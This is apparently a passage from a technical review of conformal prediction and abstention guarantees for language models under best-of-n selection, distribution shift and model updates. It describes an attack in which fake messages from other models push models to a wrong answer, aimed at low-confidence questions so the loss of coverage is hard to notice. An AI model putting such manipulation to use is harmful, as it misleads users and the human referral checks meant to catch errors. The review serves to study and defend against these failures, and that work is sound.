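A system can also generate n solutions to each question and return the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-n sampling. This breaks exchangeability even though the questions, model, probe and threshold stay the same. The calibration set contains one solution per question, generated without selection by score, while each returned answer is the highest-scoring of n. Its score tends to be higher than that of an unselected solution, so it is not equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

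The change would do no harm if selection raised only the scores of right answers. Suppose a model always solves 90 of 100 problems and always fails the other ten. Half of its right solutions score above the threshold, and so do 2% of its wrong ones. A failed problem then has a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted with one solution, but a chance of 1 − 0.98³², or 48%, with 32:

| | One solution | Best of 32 |
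|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Selective risk | 0.4% | 5.0% |

This treats the 32 scores as independent. Solutions to the same problem usually resemble one another, so the real increase would be smaller.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found such an increase with a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score responses. Standard best-of-n sampling let through more than twice as many unacceptable responses with 32 candidates as with one. They propose generating candidates in small batches and stopping once one passes a threshold. This saves compute, but in the example above it would accept just as many wrong answers, because a failed problem would still get up to 32 chances.

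Balaji tested selection on GSM8K problems not used in the earlier experiments, 149 for Qwen3.5-4B and 243 for Qwen3-4B, with 32 solutions to each problem. In each of 1,000 random splits, the system calibrated the threshold on ordinary solutions to half the problems, then applied it to the best of n solutions to each remaining problem. The last three columns give the error rate among accepted answers as a multiple of the target error rate, which was 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B.

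| Model and signal | Splits with a certificate | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |

In the last row, the error rate reached about 15%. Qwen3-4B gets 11% of these problems wrong when it gives one solution to each and never abstains, so combining selection with a certified threshold made its answers worse. The 15% figure is based on about 45 of the 1,000 splits, all drawn from the same 243 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain.

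Only the probe on Qwen3.5-4B had nearly the same error rate at 32 candidates as at one. It was also the only signal whose selected solutions kept getting more accurate as candidates were added. The total gain was 7.7 percentage points according to the paper's text, but 3.8 according to its appendix. On Qwen3-4B, the accuracy of the probe's choice peaked at two candidates and then fell by about three percentage points.

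Differences in the upper tails of the scores could explain the contrast. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) point out in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that best-of-n sampling succeeds only if the highest-scoring right solution beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the top score usually comes from whichever group, right or wrong, has the higher average, but with many candidates it comes from the extreme upper end, where the group with the wider spread has the advantage.

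For normally distributed scores, suppose right solutions have the higher mean (μ_c against μ_w) but wrong ones have the larger standard deviation (σ_w against σ_c). The best wrong score then catches up with the best right score at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right solutions and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If right solutions have the wider spread, more candidates keep helping. The Qwen3.5-4B probe may have given few wrong solutions very high scores. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the Qwen3-4B probe, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Yano and colleagues studied reward models, not probes.

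### A failure rate that could hardly look bad

Balaji also found that the error rate among accepted test answers exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of splits for any signal and any number of candidates. This is below the 10% that δ permits, even though the guarantee no longer applied.

Most splits produced no certificate, and these count as successes, as they did in the simulations. For the probe on Qwen3-4B, only 4.5% of splits had a certificate, so the share of splits counted as failures would have stayed below 10% even if every certificate had failed. The same is true of confidence on both models, so of the four combinations in the table, only the probe on Qwen3.5-4B could have exceeded 10%. Someone monitoring a deployed system should therefore count errors among the answers it gives.

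### Calibrating on selected answers

The operator can fix this by selecting calibration answers in the same way as new ones. For best-of-32 sampling, the operator generates 32 solutions to each calibration question, keeps the one with the highest score and grades only that one. Calibration answers and new answers then come from the same process, so the usual proof applies again. Calibration needs the same number of labels but 32 times as many generations, and the certificate holds only for selection from 32 candidates.

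Selection across questions is harder to handle. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) consider cases where people look at a batch of predictions and act on only some of them. They cite a drug-discovery dataset in which more than 30% of the prediction sets that marked a compound as active were wrong, although the nominal error rate was 1%.

Their method builds a separate reference set for each selected case. If a laboratory picks the ten most promising of 100 new compounds, the method replaces each of the ten with each calibration compound in turn and checks whether the laboratory's rule would have picked the replacement. Only the calibration compounds that pass go into the reference set. They are exchangeable with the selected compound given the selection, so the method can calibrate on them. This works for any selection rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration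 examples.

In Balaji's experiment, calibrating on selected answers restored the guarantee but left little coverage. With confidence as the score, raising the number of candidates from one to 32 reduced mean coverage from 1.9% to 0.2% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 5.4% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, it fell from 2.6% to almost zero. Selection did little to make these answers more accurate, and it probably pushed both right and wrong answers towards the top of the score range, where they are harder to tell apart.

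For the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, coverage rose from 9% to 22%. Selection had lowered that model's error rate from 20% to 12%, below the 16% target, so the rule no longer had to abstain to meet it. The correction therefore helps when the score is good enough to select more accurate answers.

### Models that read each other's answers

Exchangeability can also fail because of what other models write. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models questions from the same datasets with six invented messages from other models, such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)." When all six messages named the same wrong option, the models often adopted it.

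The prediction sets were built to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but with the false messages they did so only 74% of the time. Messages that disagreed with one another, or that all named the right answer, did not cause such a drop. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage stayed at 90% for Gemma 2 9B but fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. It also fell, to 63%, for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which Hu and Su tested separately.

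An attacker can make the damage hard to notice. In one test, Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and attacked only the 10% of questions on which the combined system was least confident. An attacker can pick out these questions without knowing the right answers. Set coverage on them fell from 92% to 52%, while coverage across all questions fell only from 90% to 86%.

The attack also affects rules for when a system can act without a person. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has three models debate a question over four rounds, then averages their stated probabilities to build a prediction set. The system acts on the answer if the set has only one member and otherwise refers the question to a person. The models ended up unanimous and wrong in 586 cases. With α at 5%, the final set had a single member in only 18% of those cases, so the rule would have referred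 the other 82% to a person.

Hu and Su applied this rule to their averaged system. Among questions where the false messages turned a right answer into a wrong one, 12% ended with a set containing only the wrong answer, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B alone. The 12% is about 8 questions in a test set of 150. The averaged system answered only about 14 of the 150 without involving a person, so more than half of those answers were wrong.

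Hu and Su say this defeats the published defense, which slightly overstates their result. They calibrated on models working alone, whereas Mengdie Wang and colleagues calibrate on answers from the debate itself and claim a guarantee only for a fixed round of an unchanged debate. Hu and Su's result is a warning against certifying a model in isolation and then connecting it to others. A compromised participant would also break Wang and colleagues' guarantee, but nobody has measured by how much.

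Reweighting the calibration questions can't repair this, because the attack doesn't change the questions. Calibrating on answers given under the false messages restored set coverage to 90%, but the system then acted without a person on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack. The operator would also have to know in advance what the false messages look like.

These experiments used token probabilities, and the guarantee was for prediction sets, so they are indirect evidence about probes. A probe applied to the question before the messages arrive would give the same score whether or not the model later adopts the wrong answer. A probe applied to the finished answer could detect the change, but the activations would be unlike those in its training data.

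## Repairing the guarantee after a shift

The most reliable repair is to grade a sample of answers to the new questions and calibrate again. This restores exchangeability but can take a few hundred labels every time the questions change. Other methods are designed to use fewer new labels or none, but they either replace exchangeability with another assumption or give a weaker guarantee.

### Giving the old questions new weights

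*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues, covers covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Some kinds of question become more common, but the model answers any particular question correctly as often as before. The method weights each calibration question by its density ratio, which is how many times more common that kind of question is in deployment than in the calibration set.

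In the earlier example with nine multiple-choice questions and 80% set coverage, suppose six questions are about history, with misfit scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26 and 0.48, and three are about medicine, with scores of 0.35, 0.62 and 0.91. In deployment, two thirds of the questions are medical instead of one third. Medical questions therefore get a weight of 2 and history questions a weight of ½.

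A new medical question also has a weight of 2, so the total is 3 + 6 + 2 = 11. The threshold is the lowest misfit at which the accumulated weight reaches 80% of the total, or 8.8. The accumulated weight is 7 at a misfit of 0.62 and 9 at 0.91, so the threshold rises from 0.62 to 0.91. The set now includes every option with a probability of at least 9%, instead of 38%. If all the new questions were medical, the history questions would have a weight of zero. That would leave only the three medical questions, which are too few for an 80% guarantee, so every set would have to include all the options.

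The same weights can correct an estimate of selective risk. In an earlier example, a rule accepted 400 history answers with 10 errors and 100 answers about drug doses with 30 errors, for a selective risk of 8%. Suppose the calibration set had 800 history questions and 200 about drug doses, but the two topics are equally common in deployment. The weights are 0.625 for history and 2.5 for drug doses, and the weighted selective risk is 81.25/500, or about 16%. The operator would need a stricter threshold to get back to 8%.

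Unequal weights also make the estimate less certain. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 320 for these 500 answers. Some proofs give much looser bounds than the effective sample size suggests. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small group is about 21 times more common among the new inputs, while the frequency of all other inputs hardly changes. Bounds that scale with the largest weight become as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller, although the effective sample size falls far less.

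Reweighting needs no new labels, but it needs the density ratio and calibration data that includes every kind of question that appears after the shift. It couldn't have made Balaji's certificates valid on logic puzzles, because GSM8K has no logic puzzles to reweight. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) point out in *KMM-CP* that the finite-sample guarantee is also lost when the density ratio is estimated. Their method, which they tested on molecules, can restrict predictions to new inputs that resemble the calibration data. For a language model, this would mean declining unfamiliar questions whatever their confidence score.

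*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses similar weights for label shift, where the labels change in frequency but the inputs with each label look the same as before. If the label is whether an answer is right, label shift is a change in base error. For the earlier rise from 20% to 40%, wrong answers get a weight of 2 and right answers 0.75. The operator only has to estimate the new base error, but must assume that the scores of right and wrong answers keep their old distributions. Balaji's probe separated right from wrong answers less well on StrategyQA than on GSM8K, so this correction would have been too small.

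### The coverage gap

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), make no assumption about the kind of shift and instead bound how much set coverage it can cost. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the result, for weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance,

set coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ (from i = 1 to n) w̃ᵢ · dᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

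Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if calibration question i and the new question swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

Suppose 50 of 100 calibration questions are recent, each with a distance of 0.02, and the other 50 are old, each with a distance of 0.30. With equal weights, the loss is at most (50 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.30)/101, or about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee drops from 90% to 74%. If the old questions get a weight of 0.1, the loss is at most 4.5 points, but the effective sample size falls from 100 to about 60.

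For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink with age, such as 0.99 for the latest question, 0.99² for the one before it, and so on. These weights sum to less than 99 no matter how many questions the operator has graded, so old labels soon stop helping.

The bound shows why recent questions deserve more weight, but it doesn't give an operator a usable number, because measuring the distances would require labels from the new distribution. An operator with enough of those labels could recalibrate instead.

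### Weights from text embeddings

Operators rarely know the density ratio for free text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate it from the questions' wording in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. A small language model turns each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier learns to tell calibration questions from a batch of unlabelled new ones. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier gives a calibration question a 75% chance of being new, its weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The new question's own weight could be very large, so the method replaces it with the largest weight in the calibration set.

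The experiments covered 16 open-weight models and multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. Calibrating on one subject and testing on another gave 272 subject pairs, and the target was 90% set coverage. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well short of the target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. Reweighting raised the median set coverage for every model and helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst. It also made the sets modestly larger.

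The sets could grow most on the hardest transfers even if the weights were matched to the wrong questions. If the largest weight makes up more than 10% of the total, the recipe for a 90% target puts every option in the set. By Lin and colleagues' bounds, this must happen when the effective sample size is below 9 and can't happen when it is above 81. The classifier easily separates very different subjects, which tends to make the weights more uneven and could therefore enlarge the sets. Shuffling the weights among the calibration questions would test whether it matters which questions get the large weights.

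The theoretical guarantee for this method also has a gap that nobody can measure without new labels. The gap is small if questions with similar embeddings have similar misfit scores. That is plausible for two questions about the same disease, but less so if a small change in wording makes a question much harder.

None of these reweighting methods uses the answering model's activations. Activations might show which questions the model processes in similar ways, but they contain thousands of numbers, so a classifier could separate the two groups even more easily and produce more extreme weights. Even a linear probe identified JSON prompts perfectly. Weighting only by the probe score used for abstention would avoid this problem, but it would require answers with the same score to be right as often as before, and the failed transfers to new tasks give little reason to expect that.

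### Certify or refuse

A certificate for selective risk is not much use if the rule answers almost no questions. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires both a selective risk of at most α and a coverage of at least β on the new questions. The procedure either certifies a threshold as meeting both requirements or certifies none. It uses labelled old questions and unlabelled new ones, and assumes covariate shift with a density ratio no greater than some limit B.

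The operator can easily check the coverage requirement by running the model on the unlabelled questions and counting how many pass the threshold. Checking the error rate requires the density ratio. Liu and colleagues prove that if the ratio is unknown, no amount of data is enough in general, even if the shift makes no kind of question more than twice as common.

A simplified version of their construction, with a huge number of very narrow topics arranged in pairs, shows why. In each pair, the model gets one topic wrong 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, so the average error rate is 50%. In deployment, one topic in each pair becomes 1.5 times as common and the other becomes half as common. The error rate rises to 62.5% if the harder topics become more common and falls to 37.5% if the easier ones do.

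To tell these cases apart, the operator needs graded old questions and unlabelled new questions from the same pairs. If there are enough pairs, hardly any will contain both, so the data look almost the same in either case. A procedure that rarely certifies wrongly must then usually refuse to certify, even when the target is achievable. Collecting more data doesn't help, because there could always be enough topics to keep this overlap rare.

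The proof uses targets of 50% for both risk and coverage, and real shifts are probably less intricate than the ones it considers. But it still means that a method without new labels has to assume some structure in the shift. Liu and colleagues assume that the density ratio is constant within groups of questions that the operator defines in advance. They estimate one ratio per group and allow for the uncertainty in each estimate.

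With that allowance, the procedure issued certificates in only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, while a version that knew the true ratios did so in 583. Neither broke its guarantee. A method that used the estimated ratios without a safety margin issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, but failed significantly more often than allowed in 662 of them. In one set of simulations, the number of labels needed closely followed how uneven the weights were among accepted answers (a rank correlation of 0.94), and was almost unrelated to how uneven they were overall (0.03). A few heavily weighted questions therefore add little to the number of labels needed if the rule declines to answer them.

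Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure on real questions, with labelled examples from SQuAD (Wikipedia passages) and new questions from NewsQA (news articles). They asked for at most 10% wrong answers and at least 60% coverage, with 95% confidence. The procedure refused in all 2,000 resampled runs, half with Llama 3 8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Labels examined afterwards suggest that refusal was right. At a 10% error rate, the available scores would have let Llama answer about 5% of the NewsQA questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Even at a 20% error rate, DeepSeek would have answered only about 53%. The method without a safety margin approved a threshold for Llama in nearly every run, and about 28% of the answers were then wrong. But the refusal alone is weak evidence that the target was out of reach, because the procedure also refuses in most simulated settings where the version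 with the true ratios does not.

### Adjusting the threshold as answers come in

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès's adaptive conformal inference (2021) assumes nothing about how the questions change, but needs feedback during deployment. For an abstention rule that answers when the score is at least λ, the update after question t is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 if the system gave a wrong answer and 0 if it gave a right answer or declined. With a step size γ of 0.01 and α at 10%, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009, and anything else lowers it by 0.001. The threshold is therefore in balance when one question in ten gets a wrong answer.

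If the threshold stays between 0 and 1, summing the updates shows that the share of questions answered wrongly over T questions differs from α by at most 1/(γT). With γ at 0.01, that is 10 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1 point after 10,000. The bound follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sequence of questions, even one that an adversary chooses.

But this bounds only the long-run average of joint risk. If the model starts getting everything wrong, the rule can still meet a 10% target by answering one question in ten, even though every answer is wrong.

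Kotte tested the adaptive threshold under gradual and abrupt changes. When the test data came from later in the same datasets, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 cases and the adaptive one in 1 of 25. When Kotte oversampled hard examples up to threefold, the fixed threshold's failure rate rose from 8% to 56%, while the adaptive threshold's stayed below 12%. On transfers between datasets, such as from news text to social media, both missed a 10% target for selective risk in 14 of 16 cases. In the few runs that met the target, the model answered almost nothing. Varying the adaptive threshold's step size between 0.001 and 0.1 did not change how many transfers missed the target.

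However, Kotte prints the update with the opposite sign, so a wrong answer lowers the threshold and lets more answers through. The results suggest that the code used the same sign. In 8 of the 16 transfers, the adaptive rule answered at least 90% of inputs, with an average loss of 43% to 73%. In one of these, the joint risk was about 52%, and at that rate a correct update with a step size of 0.01 would have moved the threshold across its entire range within about 240 inputs. Larger steps, which should have corrected the threshold faster, also increased the number of transfers that violated the joint target from 9 to 12.

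The 14 failures are therefore weak evidence against adaptive conformal inference, and the results for gradual drift need rechecking too. A correct version would still have struggled to control selective risk on these transfers, because the base error was at least 40% on every new dataset. Even with a score that perfectly separated correct answers from errors, the rule would have had to abstain on at least a third of the inputs.

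### What feedback on declined questions adds

Users can rate only the answers they see, so a deployed system usually gets no feedback on the questions it declines. Kotte argues that feedback on answered questions alone can't support a guarantee under arbitrary shift. Suppose a procedure guarantees that the share of wrong answers among those given so far will never exceed α. An adversary can make the first answer wrong, which puts the share at 100%, so the procedure can keep the guarantee only by declining every question.

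The argument is correct, but it rules out the promise whatever feedback the system gets. The system decides whether to answer a question before it gets feedback on that question, so its first answer could be wrong even if someone graded every declined question afterwards.

Kotte's alternative is a monitor that receives the correct label for every question and provides a different guarantee. For each of several fixed thresholds, it keeps an upper confidence limit on the average risk over all past questions that scored above that threshold, including those it declined. It answers only when at least one threshold's limit is at most α. With high probability, all these limits hold at every moment, however the questions change.

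Limiting the error rate on past answers doesn't limit it on the next ones. Suppose 1,000 past questions scored above the threshold and the model got 20 of them wrong. If the model then gets everything wrong, it can make another 88 errors before the average error rate reaches 10%. The safety margin in the confidence limit would stop the monitor earlier, but not immediately.

Kotte reports that the monitor had no violations on the same 16 transfers. A system that answers nothing would also have none, so the share of inputs answered matters too. Kotte highlights a range of 65% to 97%, but it comes from other data on which the target was feasible.

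Full feedback still has an advantage after a bad period, because the monitor can use declined questions to detect that the model has become reliable again. A system with feedback only on its own answers has to answer, and risk errors, to detect the recovery. Grading a random sample of the declined questions would give part of this advantage with fewer labels.

### A weaker promise from ratings of given answers

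*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses only a thumbs up or down on the answers the system gives. An adversary may choose each question based on everything that has happened so far, but doesn't know the current threshold, which the system draws at random. The system learns to favor thresholds that have done well.

The method compares thresholds by their total loss. With 30,000 questions and a 10% target, a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one about 0.99, and an abstention about 0.105, so one error adds as much loss as nine or ten abstentions. Regret is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. Lee, Jung and Park prove that regret grows only with the square root of the number of questions.

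They then use low regret to bound selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong. One of the available thresholds declines every question, so its total loss is known in advance. Low regret means that the system's total loss can't be much higher than that. Since each abstention adds a loss only slightly above α, the number of wrong answers can't be much more than α times the number of answers given.

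A single rating also provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.8 is right, every threshold up to 0.8 would have returned it and had the same loss. If the system declines the question, it can determine the loss only for thresholds that would also have declined it. With 1,000 thresholds, using this information makes the regret bound roughly 30 times smaller than that of a standard algorithm that learns about one threshold at a time.

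The bound allows early mistakes, so the argument about a wrong first answer doesn't rule it out. But it tightens slowly: with 1,000 thresholds, 50% coverage, a 10% target and 90% confidence, it guarantees a selective risk of at most about 24% after 30,000 questions and about 12% after a million.

The measured error rates were much closer to the target. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B answered 60,000 questions from a random mix of TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. The score was agreement among five samples, and the target error rate was 10%.

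| Share from Natural Questions | Selective risk, GPT-5.4 | Selective risk, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

The error rate was 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, whatever the mix of the two. The average met the target only when enough TriviaQA questions offset the harder Natural Questions ones, so someone who asked only the harder kind would have received a wrong answer about one time in five or six. A language model supplied the ratings, and it agreed with people 92% of the time on a sample of about 4,300 responses to Natural Questions. Real users may rate answers less reliably, particularly when they ask because they don't know the answer.

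Lee, Jung and Park didn't test probes, but their guarantee holds for any score. Their method's advantage over adaptive conformal inference is that it bounds selective risk instead of joint risk. Both methods need continuing feedback, and neither guarantees anything about a particular answer.

### After a model update

An update to the language model breaks the assumption behind covariate shift even if users keep asking the same questions. The model may now get questions right that it used to get wrong, and the reverse. Reweighting the old calibration set cannot correct for this, because its labels describe the old model's answers.

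The operator can keep the questions but has to run the new model on them and grade the new answers. This takes little work if a program can check the new answers against reference answers. If experts graded the old answers by hand, they have to redo most of that grading.

The old probe may still work after a light update. Its weights don't depend on the new labels, so the operator can use all of those labels for calibration, and the resulting certificate is valid however the activations have changed. But if the update moved the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, the probe will rank answers poorly and coverage will fall sharply. The operator then has to train a new probe on separate labelled answers. A new probe is always needed if the new model's vectors have a different length. Choosing between the old and new probes also requires separate data, or a correction for testing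 both.

A probe that reads a separate observer model, like the one Rathmayr and colleagues built, avoids part of this work, since the observer doesn't change. The threshold still needs recalibration, because the new model makes different errors and writes different text.

An online method such as Lee, Jung and Park's can treat an update as one more shift. When they switched to a different score mid-stream, the selective risk still moved towards the target, but the system abstained more and took longer to get there. Users receive the extra errors until the risk reaches the target.

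Each update also adds another chance of issuing a wrong certificate. If each certificate may be wrong with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in ten updates could be far higher than 10%. To keep that overall chance to 10%, the operator can allow each certificate only 1%. For a single cut-off and a 10% target error rate, this raises the minimum number of error-free answers from 22 to 44. The calibration questions must also stay out of the new model's training data. Otherwise the model would do better on them than on its users' questions, and the certificate would understate its error rate.
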